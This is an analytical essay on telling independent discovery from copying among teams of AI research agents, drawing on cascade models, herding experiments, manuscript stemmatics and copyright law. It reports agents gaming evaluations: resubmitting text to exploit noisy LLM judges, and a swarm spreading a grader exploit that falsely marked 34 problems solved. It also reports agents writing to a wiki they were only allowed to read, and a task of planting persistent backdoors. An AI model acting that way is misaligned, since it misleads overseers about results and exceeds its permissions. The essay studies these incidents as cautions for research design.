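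The four agents could read one another's files and did so 37 times in the first 15.8 hours. The record has only totals for twelve-hour blocks, so nobody can tell whether an agent saw another's choice of data before making its own. Shared ancestry seems more likely than copying, because the choices came so early and the agents had not yet written any notes for their teammates. Zhou and colleagues attribute the early convergence to the preferences that four copies of one model start with. They also cite Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) for the same tendency among agents that share a model, software and context.

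Whatever the cause, the four choices are poor evidence that this was the best dataset, because no agent ran a controlled comparison with another source. One agent later trained a new model on other data, and it scored about 55 when the team's best was near 62. But the team had spent a day and a half refining the models based on the original dataset, so the comparison was unfair.

### Running a whole project twice

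Rerunning a project provides a cleaner comparison if the new agents cannot read the first run's work. One research group reran two of its automated alignment projects, each with several Claude agents that could read one another's submissions within a run.

In the first project, the agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, and make the backdoor survive further training. The scoring turned out to be too easy, so the agents designed harder tests and worked on those instead. The second fleet had one agent fewer but otherwise the same set-up. It also concluded that the scoring was too easy, built harder tests and tried equivalent strategies.

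The other project asked for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions about AI safety had spread to the people who research it. Language models judged the drafts, and their scores varied randomly. The agents noticed this and kept resubmitting the same text, hoping for a lucky score. For the rerun, the group changed the Claude model, the number of agents and the time limit, and did not intervene. The new agents exploited the judges in the same way.

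Without anyone suggesting it, both fleets also found the same unusual piece of evidence. They examined the code of Inspect, a framework for testing AI models, and discovered that one of its test suites had a Claude model written into it. Each then calculated Claude's share of the changes to Inspect's code and used that figure as its main evidence.

A match this specific would look like plagiarism between two students. It is much weaker evidence of copying between copies of a model or closely related models, because their weights can be a common source, like the fraternity file in Salmon's example. The match also does little to support the conclusion, because even if both runs are correct about Claude's share of the code changes, that share doesn't show that Claude has changed any researcher's opinions.

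These reruns show that detailed matches can occur without contact, but not how often. Agents within a fleet could read one another's work, so each fleet counts as one observation, and each project has only two.

### Tasks on which copies diverge

Agents seem most likely to choose the same method when the literature offers an obvious approach. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on problems from real AI research, includes a task on continual learning, where a model must learn new things without forgetting old ones. In more than twenty runs, every method combined small trainable add-ons to the model with a penalty for changing the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. The agents gave their methods different names, such as SACL, CoSiLoRA and ELoRA, so a reader comparing only the names would have missed the match.

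*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) found more variety among eight separate runs. The runs used the same model and starting point but stopped improving at very different scores. Each tended to settle into its own small region of ideas, an "idea basin", and keep refining what it had found there. Scores also varied widely on four other tasks.

These results are compatible because small random differences can grow over a long search, as each agent builds on its own earlier work. A single choice, such as which dataset or well-known technique to start with, is less affected by chance, so the same agents might nearly always agree on the first step but rarely on the final method. A match rate from one kind of task, or even one stage of a task, is a poor predictor of the rate for another.

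### Ideas from different models

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026), the largest comparison so far of ideas from different models, suggests that changing the model adds only a little variety. Tang and Yang combined five language models with five kinds of agent software and generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. For each idea, they gave the agent five related papers and told it to propose something new. All but the simplest kind of software could also search for more papers.

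Tang and Yang converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the cosine distance between pairs of ideas in the same area. A distance of 0 means the two lists point in the same direction, and larger distances mean less similar ideas. The average distance was 0.554 for the AI ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers. The AI ideas were closer together in eleven of the twelve scientific fields, all except mathematics. When two ideas came from different language models, the average distance was 0.570, so changing the model closed less than half of the gap between AI ideas and human papers.

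The gap is fairly small, and the models may not explain all of it. An idea based on five papers from one area may fall somewhere between them whichever model writes it. Four of the five language models were open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, much weaker than the ones that now run research projects. But greater ability did not obviously bring more variety, since the ideas from the fifth model, GPT-5.4, were the closest together, at 0.518. The study covers only proposals, not experiments, so the distances cannot show how often agents would report the same result.

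*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* reports that, after adjusting for similarity, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ones, and ten hypotheses from ten different models amounted to only 3.6.

Models from different companies can also miss the same things. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents that wrote code, screened job applicants or reviewed papers. Neither new random draws nor a mixture of models noticeably reduced the harm from agents becoming alike, and models from different families often had the same blind spots. The paper cites growing evidence of such similarity across model families, including work by Jiang and colleagues on an "artificial hivemind".

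### Measuring the rate with an isolated arm

Because match rates vary so much, anyone who wants to interpret an agreement needs a rate for the task in question. The most direct way to get one is to run an isolated arm, a group of agents that have the same task as the connected team but no access to one another's work. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down what will count as the same finding before looking at any results.
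2. Give the isolated agents the same model, prompt, tools, literature, test and budget as the connected team.
3. Remove every channel between them, including the forum, the leaderboard, the code store and any common memory, and block access to the connected team's results.
4. Count how many isolated agents report the finding, and divide by the number that worked on the task, including those that found nothing.

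The baseline is the rate at which agents of this kind report the finding without any contact with one another. If it is 95%, five separate agents will all report the finding 77% of the time, so unanimity in a connected team of five needs no further explanation. If it is 60%, five separate agents will all report it only 8% of the time, so unanimity in the connected team would suggest that the agents influenced one another.

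An influenced agent's finding may still be true, but a reader should not count it as an independent discovery.

None of the team experiments above includes a full isolated arm. Chen and colleagues came closest by removing the forum in one run, but they reported only how the score changed, not whether the agents' methods became more varied. Zhou and colleagues say a campaign without sharing is still needed to show how much the team adds. Cost should not be a great obstacle, since Wen and colleagues' agents cost about $22 an hour each. At that rate, ten isolated agents working for a full day would cost roughly $5,300.

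A study arm with few agents gives only a rough estimate of how often agents reach a finding. If six of ten isolated agents report it, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 31% to 83%. If none of the ten reports it, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, which would produce zero reports about one time in twenty.

Some findings also require more than one agent. Zhou and colleagues' best models combined training by all four agents, so an agent working alone could not have produced them. Findings like these should be compared with the results of several complete teams that cannot read one another's work, counting each team as one observation regardless of its size.

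### What the baseline means

The baseline is the rate at which agents detect a finding if it is true, or the rate at which a shared bias leads them to report it if it is false. A false finding can have a high baseline because the isolated arm removes contagion but not errors the agents inherit from a common source, such as a bug in a test they all use.

To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how often agents report the finding when it is false. They can sometimes measure this with a second isolated arm. Suppose agents find that a certain filter on the training data reduces sycophancy. The researchers could secretly replace the filter with one that removes the same number of examples at random, and ask new agents to evaluate it. If nine of ten agents report an improvement with the real filter and one of ten with the random one, a report of improvement is nine times as probable when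 the filter works as when it doesn't. If eight of ten report an improvement with the random filter too, the reports are only very weak evidence that the real filter works.

This control detects agents that expect an improvement and report one whether or not it occurred, and tests that show progress after any kind of training. It can miss other shared errors. For example, the real filter might happen to shorten the model's answers, and the test might score short answers as honest. The random filter would not shorten them, so the false finding would pass the control.

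Researchers can look for errors of this kind by changing one shared element at a time. They might run one isolated arm with a different test, another with a different model, and a third without the literature survey. If the finding disappears when the test changes, the original test may have produced it, and if the finding survives, that becomes less likely. Changing the model is a weaker check than it appears because models from different companies have much in common, so researchers should usually change the test first.

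## How reading one another produces agreement

Agents in a connected team can come to agree just because they see what their teammates have already reported, even if every agent reasons carefully and wants only to be right. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) both explain how this happens. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that Banerjee built his model independently, so the two papers are themselves a multiple discovery.

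### The cascade model, agent by agent

Suppose agents take turns judging whether a new training method works. Before anyone tests it, the method is equally likely to work or fail. Each agent runs one private experiment, which gives the right answer with probability p = 0.7, and then announces "works" or "fails". It can see every earlier announcement but not the experiments behind them. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

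The first agent has only its own result to go on, so it announces that result. Everyone who reads the announcement can work out what the experiment showed.

The second agent knows two results, its own and the first agent's. If they agree, it announces that answer. If they conflict, they cancel out and it tosses a coin.

If the first two announcements differ, the two experiments must have differed as well, so they cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first. If both agents announced "works", the third weighs their announcements against its own result. The first announcement is 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 times as probable if the method works as if it fails. The second counts for less, because it may have come from a coin toss. The second agent repeats a "works" with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 if the method works and 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65 if it fails, a ratio of 1.31. Together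 the two announcements have a likelihood ratio of 2.33 × 1.31 = 3.05. A "fails" result in the third agent's own experiment divides this by 2.33, which still leaves odds of 1.31 to 1 that the method works. So the third agent announces "works" whatever its experiment showed.

The fourth agent can follow the same reasoning, so it learns nothing from the third announcement. It therefore has the same evidence as the third agent had and also announces "works", as does every agent after it. This is an information cascade, in which later experiments no longer affect what anyone announces.

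Now suppose that the method really fails. The first two agents can produce three outcomes.

| First two announcements | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both "fails" | 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 | A correct cascade |
| Both "works" | 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 | A wrong cascade |
| One of each | 0.21 | The next two agents start again |

Because a disagreement returns everyone to the starting point, the probability that the team eventually ends up in a wrong cascade is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7%. For any p it is

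(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so a thousand agents are as likely to be wrong as twenty. On average, only about two and a half agents announce before the cascade begins, and the chance that ten agents announce without starting a cascade is 0.21⁵, or about 4 in 10,000.

A single agent working alone is wrong 30% of the time, so reading everyone else's conclusions reduced the error rate by only five percentage points. If 101 agents ran their experiments separately and took a vote, the majority would be wrong about 1.3 times in 100,000. The chain ran just as many experiments, but almost none of the results reached other agents. For an outsider, a hundred unanimous announcements from the chain have a likelihood ratio of 3.05, compared with 2.33 for a single announcement.

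The 25% figure assumes that an agent with balanced evidence flips a coin. In a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) assume instead that the agent follows its own result. The second announcement then always reveals the second experiment's result, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls to (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²), or 15.5%, which is still about twelve thousand times the error rate of the vote.

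### Why the first reports matter so much

Banerjee gives an example with two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Of 100 people, 99 have private information that favours B, but the one whose information favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so she goes by the initial 51% and also chooses A. This is the best choice for her, but the people after her learn nothing about her information from it, and all 100 end up at A. If she had followed her own information instead, the third person would have chosen B, and so would everyone after that.

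A team can do worse when its best-informed agent reports first. Suppose that every agent's experiment is right 70% of the time except the first agent's, which is right 71% of the time. Every later agent should then defer to the first, so the whole team is wrong 29% of the time. If the first agent is right only 69% of the time, the second should trust its own result instead. Later agents then have two results to learn from, and the team's long-run error rate falls to about 20%. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be best for the least accurate people to decide first. They doubt that this order would arise by itself, and a research team that lets its strongest model post first reverses it.

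Banerjee's formal model has a continuous range of options, only one of which is right. Each agent has some chance α of receiving a tip about the answer, and each tip is right with probability β. Agents without a tip follow someone else. The probability that nobody ever chooses the right option, however many agents take part, is

(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β))

If half the agents receive tips and half the tips are right, the chance that no agent finds the answer is one third. If they had worked separately, about a quarter of them would have found it. So agents that follow one another can miss a discovery, as well as agree on a false one.

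In the same model, two agents whose private tips match must both be right, because wrong tips scatter evenly over countless options and never coincide. This is the strongest argument for treating a very specific match as confirmation. But it assumes that errors are random. The errors of the chemists who announced element 61 were not random, and those of copies of one AI model are unlikely to be.

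Academic research gives extra credit for being first, and Banerjee considers whether that would stop people from following the crowd. It helps, because an agent gains more by backing its own result. But if the crowd grows large enough, its size outweighs the extra credit, and informed agents join it anyway.

### Why cascades are fragile

A cascade rests on the same few results after three thousand announcements as after three, though the number of agents supporting it can make it look solid. Suppose a long "works" cascade is under way, at odds of 3.05 to 1, and someone publishes a contrary result with a likelihood ratio of 2, which is weaker evidence than any one agent's private experiment. The odds drop to about 1.5 to 1. The next agent whose own experiment points to "fails" now has odds of 0.65 to 1 and announces "fails", so agents are again using their own evidence.

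Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much occasional public results help. When private signals are right 75% of the time, a line of 1,000 people ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if, on average, one additional result becomes public along the line, and to 98% if ten do. But a noisy result that appears before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because it makes the first decisions less informative.

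Agreement is different when people fear punishment or gain from matching others, because it becomes harder to break as more people join. This suggests that a team of agents could be tested by publishing a sound but modest contrary result. If agents that have agreed for days reverse themselves, their agreement rested on very little evidence. If they don't, the test is less informative, because they may have strong evidence or be conforming for some other reason.

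### Seeing evidence instead of conclusions

The outcome changes if agents publish their experimental results along with their conclusions. When the first two agents agree, the third still follows them, even against its own result. But later agents can now see that result, and a long enough run of contrary results will lead them to reverse the conclusion. The 101st agent can count 101 results, including its own, so it is as accurate as the vote.

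Agents can achieve the same by reporting probabilities. An agent whose experiment points to "works" reports 70%. The next agent reports 84% if its experiment agrees and 50% if not, so a reader can recover both results from the two numbers. Rounding makes the results unrecoverable. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a scale that stops at three-quarters, where agents with different amounts of strong evidence all report the maximum and a cascade can form. A forum on which agents label findings only as "confirmed" or "not confirmed" has the same weakness. Adding more labels usually helps, but an attractive middle option can make things worse if agents settle on it too early.

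A wrong cascade also cannot last if agents sometimes receive evidence strong enough to outweigh everything before it. A computer-checked proof is nearly that strong, so one agent with a valid proof can correct any number of teammates who believed the opposite, while an honesty score on a small benchmark is too weak to do so.

Most teams of automated researchers share more than conclusions. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, posted their code with their scores, so a simple cascade doesn't describe what happened there well. But sharing evidence creates another problem when experiments take time or money. An agent that can read a teammate's result has less reason to run the experiment again, and Bikhchandani and colleagues warn that this can slow or stop learning. If nine agents read one result and none repeats it, the team still has evidence from only one experiment.

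### Experiments with people

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in 1997, in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark and one light. Participants did not know which urn was in use. They took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back, and guessing the urn aloud for a cash reward. A ball pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. A cascade formed in roughly three-quarters of the rounds in which the earlier guesses outweighed a single draw, and some cascades settled on the wrong urn.

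The experiment shows that people will abandon their own evidence, but not that they do the calculation in the model. Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested this in *Informational cascades in the laboratory* and reported that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better than Bayes' rule did. The model also predicts a cascade in practically every long sequence, but when experimenters lined up 40 people at a time, one formed and lasted to the end in only 8 of 116 sequences because people kept breaking away. Breaking away makes a person's own choice somewhat less accurate, but it helps the group by adding fresh information to the record, as a stubborn second diner would have.

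Rewarding agreement can remove this protection. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the urn experiment and added a version that paid people for matching what others reported. They observed substantial cascades. An AI reviewer that earns a higher score for agreeing with a panel has the same incentive.

People also misjudge agreement when they have no part in producing it. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019) asked participants to estimate an unknown number. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased estimate. Some participants saw all four estimates. Others saw A's estimate and three averages, which combined A's estimate with B's, C's and D's in turn. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can calculate the other three from the averages.

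If A's estimate is 40 and the other three are each 100, the best guess is their average, 85. But a participant in the second group sees 40, 70, 70 and 70, and anyone who treats these as four separate opinions will guess 62.5, because they count A's estimate four times. Many participants made this mistake, although others corrected for the overlap almost perfectly. Most had the necessary arithmetic skills, and they did much better when Enke and Zimmermann drew their attention to the estimates behind the messages, which suggests that noticing the problem was harder than solving it. Someone who reads five agents' reports that all cite the same early run is in a similar position to the second group, but usually doesn't know exactly how each report depends on that run.

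### Parallel worlds

One sequence of choices cannot show how much of the outcome was luck. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts solved this problem by running several sequences in parallel on the Music Lab, a website that offered 48 unfamiliar songs. They divided visitors among nine "worlds". In the independent world, visitors saw only the songs. In the other eight, they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. A second experiment used the same design but listed the songs in order of popularity.

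All the worlds had the same songs and started with zero downloads, so any large difference between them had to come from the visitors' early choices. A song could be a hit in one world and fail in another. Success was more unequal and less predictable in the worlds with download counts, especially when the most popular songs were listed first.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They tested 13 models and built 17 worlds for each. One independent world held 1,440 agents. Eight worlds of 720 agents each had weak influence: agents saw how many recommendations each song had received, but the songs were in random order. Another eight worlds of the same size had strong influence, with the most recommended songs at the top. The experiment used 12,960 agents per model and 168,480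 in all.

Each agent received an invented personality with an age, a country and favourite kinds of music. The agent read the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Every recommendation raised the song's count by one before the next agent's turn. Nobody gave the agents any reason to conform, and they exchanged no messages.

To measure herding, Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of the recommendations in an influenced world, p(i), with its share in the independent world, q(i). They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

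D = Σ p(i) ln(p(i) / q(i))

The divergence measure is 0 if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. Under weak influence, the models diverged on average about nine times as far as people had, and under strong influence about four times as far.

These multiples make the changes in share look larger than they are, because divergence grows faster than the shares move. If two songs each have half the recommendations in the independent world, a shift to a 60–40 split gives a divergence of 0.020, and a shift to 80–20 gives 0.193. The second shift is three times as large as the first, but its divergence is more than nine times as large.

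Models also differed widely around these averages. Models that don't reason before they answer diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 was close to the human level under strong influence, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Across the 13 models, those that scored higher on a general index of capability tended to herd less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and a less certain −0.55 under weak influence. The models that now run research projects are considerably stronger than most of these, so they might herd less on a task this simple.

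The table shows how well a song's popularity in the independent world and its popularity among the first 30 agents or people to choose each predicted its popularity in the influenced worlds. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction.

| Population | Independent world, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Independent world, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
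| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, later choices depended almost entirely on those of the first 30 agents, which predicted them almost perfectly (0.998). The songs' independent popularity barely predicted later choices (0.12).

For the better models, influence may not explain all of the correlation with the first 30 choices. If a model favours certain titles, the choices of its first 30 copies will predict those of the next 690 fairly well even if no copy sees a count. Even in the independent worlds, the models' recommendations were much more concentrated than people's downloads, so some of the agreement arises without contact between copies.

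People and models differed most in how their choices changed over time. Hashemi and colleagues split each influenced world's choices into an earlier and a later half and checked which was closer to the independent ranking. Among people, the later half was closer in 15 of 16 worlds, as good songs that had started badly caught up. The average correlation with the independent ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among models, the changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero under strong influence. Even the more capable models, which herded less, did not reliably move toward the independent ranking.

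The comparison with people is rough, because people listened to real bands and downloaded songs, whereas the models read lyrics and made recommendations. More importantly, choosing songs is not research. No song is correct, an agent cannot test its choice, and nothing happens to an agent that chooses badly. An automated researcher that sees a popular claim can often check it. The limit on attention does carry over. An agent could read only four of the 48 lyrics, so a song with an early lead was more likely to be read at all. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read twelve lyrics instead, herding decreased, but the main patterns remained. A research agent with only enough computing time to test four methods faces a similar limit, and it may never test a method that its teammates ignored.

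Studies of questions with right answers give some reason to expect similar behaviour in research. Hashemi and colleagues cite an experiment by Qu, Fu and Hu in which wrong answers from peers did more harm than correct answers did good. In another experiment, by Han and colleagues, seven agents dealt with misinformation, and teams with more connections agreed faster but were more likely to settle confidently on something false. Training and prompting do not easily remove this weakness. Hussain and Nielbo compared remedies across 23 models and found that those that made a model resist mistaken peers generally made it less likely to learn from correct ones. Reasoning improved both abilities on questions a model could work out for itself, but the trade-off remained on questions that depended more on knowledge.

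### The same process in a scientific literature

A false consensus can form in a literature over years, even without a forum or download counts. Steven Greenberg showed how in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009). He examined the claim that the protein β-amyloid is produced in, and injures, the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He found every English-language paper in PubMed that addressed the claim and mapped the citations between them. The network had 242 papers and 675 citations.

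Greenberg found three main distortions. Authors cited papers with supporting data far more often than papers whose data weakened or refuted the claim. Many papers cited others in support of the claim without adding any data about it, so the number of supporting references grew much faster than the evidence. Some authors also cited papers that had only suggested a hypothesis as if they had shown it to be true. Greenberg found the same distortions in grant applications, where researchers used them to justify requests for money.

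The second distortion is closest to the cascade model. Each author who cites the claim without testing it is like the third agent, whose announcement reveals nothing about its own experiment, though these authors may not have run one. The first distortion makes the consensus harder to overturn than in the model. A contrary public result can end a cascade only if later researchers read it, and in this literature they mostly passed over such results. A reader would have learned very little from counting the papers in favour, but would have seen how few experiments there were by following the citations back to the original data. *Micropublications*, a proposal for recording scientific claims in machine-readable form, aims to make such tracing routine.

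Automated researchers that begin with a literature survey inherit whatever the literature has exaggerated.

### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how quickly this can happen among research agents. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, by Paglieri and colleagues, described it in September 2026. According to Clark, in *Import AI 472*, the company gave 71 mathematics problems, from easy exercises to open conjectures, to 100 agents running its model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents could post on a public message board, send private messages and read a shared library of every solution that an automatic grader had accepted. The instructions forbade cheating and said that the grader would detect it.

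The agents correctly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that made it accept an invalid shortcut. The shortcut entered the library with the accepted solution, and other agents picked it up there and later from messages. Within 27 minutes, the system had marked the remaining 34 problems as solved. The rate of "solutions" had roughly doubled when it should have been falling because the team was reaching the problems nobody had solved so far.

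Most of the agents did not use the shortcut, either because they never found out about it (62%) or because they refused and objected (24%). About 9% used it readily, and another 5% used it after hesitating.

The agents that hesitated did so for two kinds of reasons, only one of which fits the cascade model. Some saw invalid solutions pass the grader and enter the library, and concluded that the warning in their instructions was a bluff. Like the third agent in the model, they drew a sensible inference from what others had done. Others were responding to competition. Once the system marked a problem as solved, nobody else could earn credit for it, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and lose to a teammate that spent almost none. This gives an agent a reason to copy even if it learns nothing from the other agents.

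The objectors used the same channels that had spread the shortcut. One posted on the public board that all the problems had been "solved" by exploiting the flaw. Others warned teammates privately, reported the bug, proposed repairs or demanded that the organisers reopen the problems. One stopped work in protest. Open sharing carried the correction as well as the error, and a hundred isolated agents could not have warned one another. But the warnings couldn't change the result, because nobody was watching the channel for bug reports and the agents couldn't mark a solution as disputed or remove it from the library. The official record continued to show 71 problems solved when the true number was 37.

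The shortcut spread by contagion, but all the agents also shared the flawed grader. Isolating them would therefore have slowed the spread without making any accepted solution more trustworthy.

Agents without a forum may still share their work. Clark also reports that researchers found about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task required looking things up on the web, and they were supposed to be able to read pages but not write to them. They found a way to write anyway and used the wiki to ask one another for answers and pool their results. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. Anyone who judged the agents' independence by their official permissions would have counted their matching answers as separate findings.

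## Looking for signs of copying in the findings

The agents on the German wiki left posts that researchers could read. When agents leave no such record, an investigator has to compare their reports. Two reports that reach the same conclusion also contain many details that the conclusion did not require, and some of these details can reveal a link between the reports.

### What to compare

Suppose agents A and B both report that a certain filter on the training data reduces sycophancy. The table gives an invented example of each kind of match.

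| What to compare | A match that suggests a link | How it could arise without copying |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Both give the size of the data set as 12,480 when it is 12,840 | The survey that both read has the digits the wrong way round |
| Arbitrary choices | Both stop training after 700 steps | 700 is the default in a common tool |
| Names and notation | Both call the method "echo filtering" | The model tends to invent that name |
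| Order of steps | Both test on law, then cookery, then chess | The test files come in that order |
| Abandoned attempts | Both try translating the data into Latin, then drop the idea | The prompt mentions translation |
| Timing | B changes direction minutes after A posts | Both have just received the same new data |

Names are useful mainly when they match, since the agents in ResearchGym gave different names to essentially the same method.

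Abandoned attempts can show that an idea came from somewhere other than the finished report. If A's report left out the Latin experiment and B also tried it, B did not get the idea from that report. Both agents may have inherited it from their model, or B may have seen A's working notes.

Timing limits who could have copied whom, because B cannot copy something that A has not yet produced. But an idea may be older than the report that contains it. If A posts a hint on Monday and its full finding on Friday, a report that B files on Wednesday may still depend on the hint.

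### Why shared errors count for more than shared truths

Editors of ancient texts have worked on this problem for two centuries. The author's original is usually lost, and the surviving manuscripts are copies of copies. An editor needs to know which came from which, because three manuscripts copied from the same lost one count as a single piece of evidence of what the original said. Paolo Chiesa explains the standard method in Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020).

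The method relies on shared errors. Two scribes who copy a sentence correctly will agree even if they worked centuries apart from unrelated manuscripts, so their agreement isn't evidence of a link between them. If both write the same nonsense, one probably copied the other or both copied a manuscript that already contained it.

The same reasoning applies to A and B. Suppose 90% of unconnected agents report the size of the data set correctly, and a copier always repeats a correct figure. If both reports have the right size, the match is only about 1.1 times as probable with copying as without it (1 / 0.9). Now suppose A has swapped two digits. One unconnected agent in 200 would make the same slip, and a copier would repeat it half the time. If B's report contains the slip too, the match is 100 times as probable with copying as without it (0.5 / 0.005).

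Chiesa counts a shared error as good evidence of copying only if scribes are unlikely to make it independently and unlikely to correct it. Many scribes might skip a name in a list of similar names, so that error is weak evidence. So is an obvious grammatical slip, because many scribes would correct it.

Chiesa's example is Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius, which survives in three main manuscripts, now in St Gallen, London and Valenciennes. In one scene Augustus complains about the murder of so many distinguished men. The St Gallen manuscript has the correct words "ac talibus", but the other two have the meaningless "actibus". Those two also share "nimium" ("a lot") where Seneca wrote "mimum" ("mime"). Chiesa gives the second error little weight, because any scribe might replace a rare word with a common one that looks like it.

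The shared "actibus" doesn't show who copied whom. The Valenciennes manuscript has errors that the London one lacks, so it was not the source. The London manuscript is more recent, so it was not the source either. Both must descend from a lost manuscript that already contained "actibus".

Editors call an error that rules out descent in this way a separative error. According to *Error, separative*, an online reference entry, the German scholar Paul Maas required that the editor be confident a later scribe could not have removed the error by conjecture. This condition is harder to meet with AI agents. A medieval scribe could only guess at a missing line, but an agent can often correct a wrong number in a teammate's report by running the code again. The absence of A's errors from B's report is therefore weak evidence that B didn't use A.

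The method sometimes failed on manuscripts too. A careful scribe with two manuscripts could take the better reading from each, producing a copy that might look like the best of all but added no independent evidence. Editors call this contamination, and Maas thought it had no remedy. An agent that combines the best parts of five forum posts does much the same thing.

The method also assumes that scribes rarely make the same unusual error independently, but copies of one AI model may do so often. If 40% of isolated agents make a certain arithmetic slip, and an agent copying a report that contains it would keep it half the time, then finding the slip in both reports is only 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 times as likely under copying as under independent work. Still, whatever the source of a shared error, the two reports are not separate checks on anything that depends on it.

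### Three shared choices

Arbitrary choices can be as revealing as errors. Suppose that A and B both removed training examples with a flattery score above 0.65, stopped training after 700 steps and tested the result on 300 questions. Unconnected researchers make these choices 10%, 5% and 20% of the time. The probability that such a researcher would match A on all three is

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001

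or one in 1,000. If a copier keeps each choice with probability 0.8, it keeps all three with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. The likelihood ratio for copying is therefore 0.512 / 0.001 = 512.

But A and B may be copies of one model. Suppose agents running this model make the same three choices 50%, 40% and 60% of the time without any contact. An agent would then match A on all three with probability 0.12, and the ratio falls to about 4. An investigator who began with a 10% suspicion of copying would raise it to 98% using the first set of rates, but only to 32% using these.

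The rates must therefore come from isolated reruns of the same task. With only ten reruns, a choice that appears in none of them could still have a true rate of 26%. If all three rates were that high, the ratio would be about 29 instead of 512.

Multiplying the rates is also valid only if the choices are unrelated. If 5% of researchers use a public code template that sets all three, at least 5% will match A, and the ratio can be no higher than about 10. The investigator can detect such links by counting how often the choices occur together in isolated reruns.

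**Mismatches count as well.** If unconnected researchers make a choice 10% of the time, the probability of a mismatch on that choice is 0.9 without copying and 0.2 with copying. Two such mismatches would reduce the ratio from 512 to about 25. An investigator who lists only the matches will exaggerate the case for copying, especially after a long search. Two unconnected reports with 60 comparable choices, each with a 5% chance of matching, will have three matches on average. The investigator should therefore decide which choices to compare before reading the second report.

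### Similarity and access

Even a ratio of 512 is little evidence of copying if B had no way of seeing A's work. In American copyright cases, a plaintiff who has no direct evidence of copying normally shows both access, meaning that the defendant had a reasonable chance to see or hear the earlier work, and similarity between the two works.

The Seventh Circuit's *Selle v. Gibb* (1984) shows what happens when evidence of access is missing. Ronald Selle wrote "Let It End" in 1975. He played it two or three times around Chicago and sent it to eleven music companies. Eight returned the material and three never replied. In 1978 he heard the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love", thought he recognised his own tune, and sued.

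Arrand Parsons, a professor of music, compared the first eight bars of Selle's song and the Bee Gees' song and found 24 notes with the same pitch and position, out of 34 in Selle's and 40 in the Bee Gees'. He testified that the two songs could not have been written independently. Maurice Gibb, one of the Bee Gees, mistook part of Selle's melody for his own band's song. The legal scholar Cronin comments that the mistake confirms that the melodies are alike but doesn't show that Gibb had heard Selle's song before. The jury sided with Selle, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the judge's decision.

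The court found only a bare possibility that the Bee Gees had heard the song. The band also submitted a work tape of themselves putting the tune together bit by bit at a French studio. The tape did not seem to include the start of that work, but Selle did little to challenge the band's account. An AI agent's log can also miss the start. If it begins after the agent has read a teammate's post, a convincing record of later work doesn't rule out copying.

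Parsons had also not ruled out a common source. He had not compared the two songs with other popular music. Yet the evidence included a tape that mixed passages from both songs with Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, a Beatles song and earlier songs by Barry Gibb, and the judges heard at least superficial similarities among them all. An expert who compares two agents' reports with each other, but not with reports from isolated agents, makes the same omission.

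Selle's lawyer suggested that a plaintiff with less evidence of access should have to show more similarity. The court knew of no authority for this but thought it appropriate, and Bayes' rule supports it. If the chance that B saw and copied A's work was one in 10,000 before anyone compared the reports, a likelihood ratio of 512 raises it only to about 5%.

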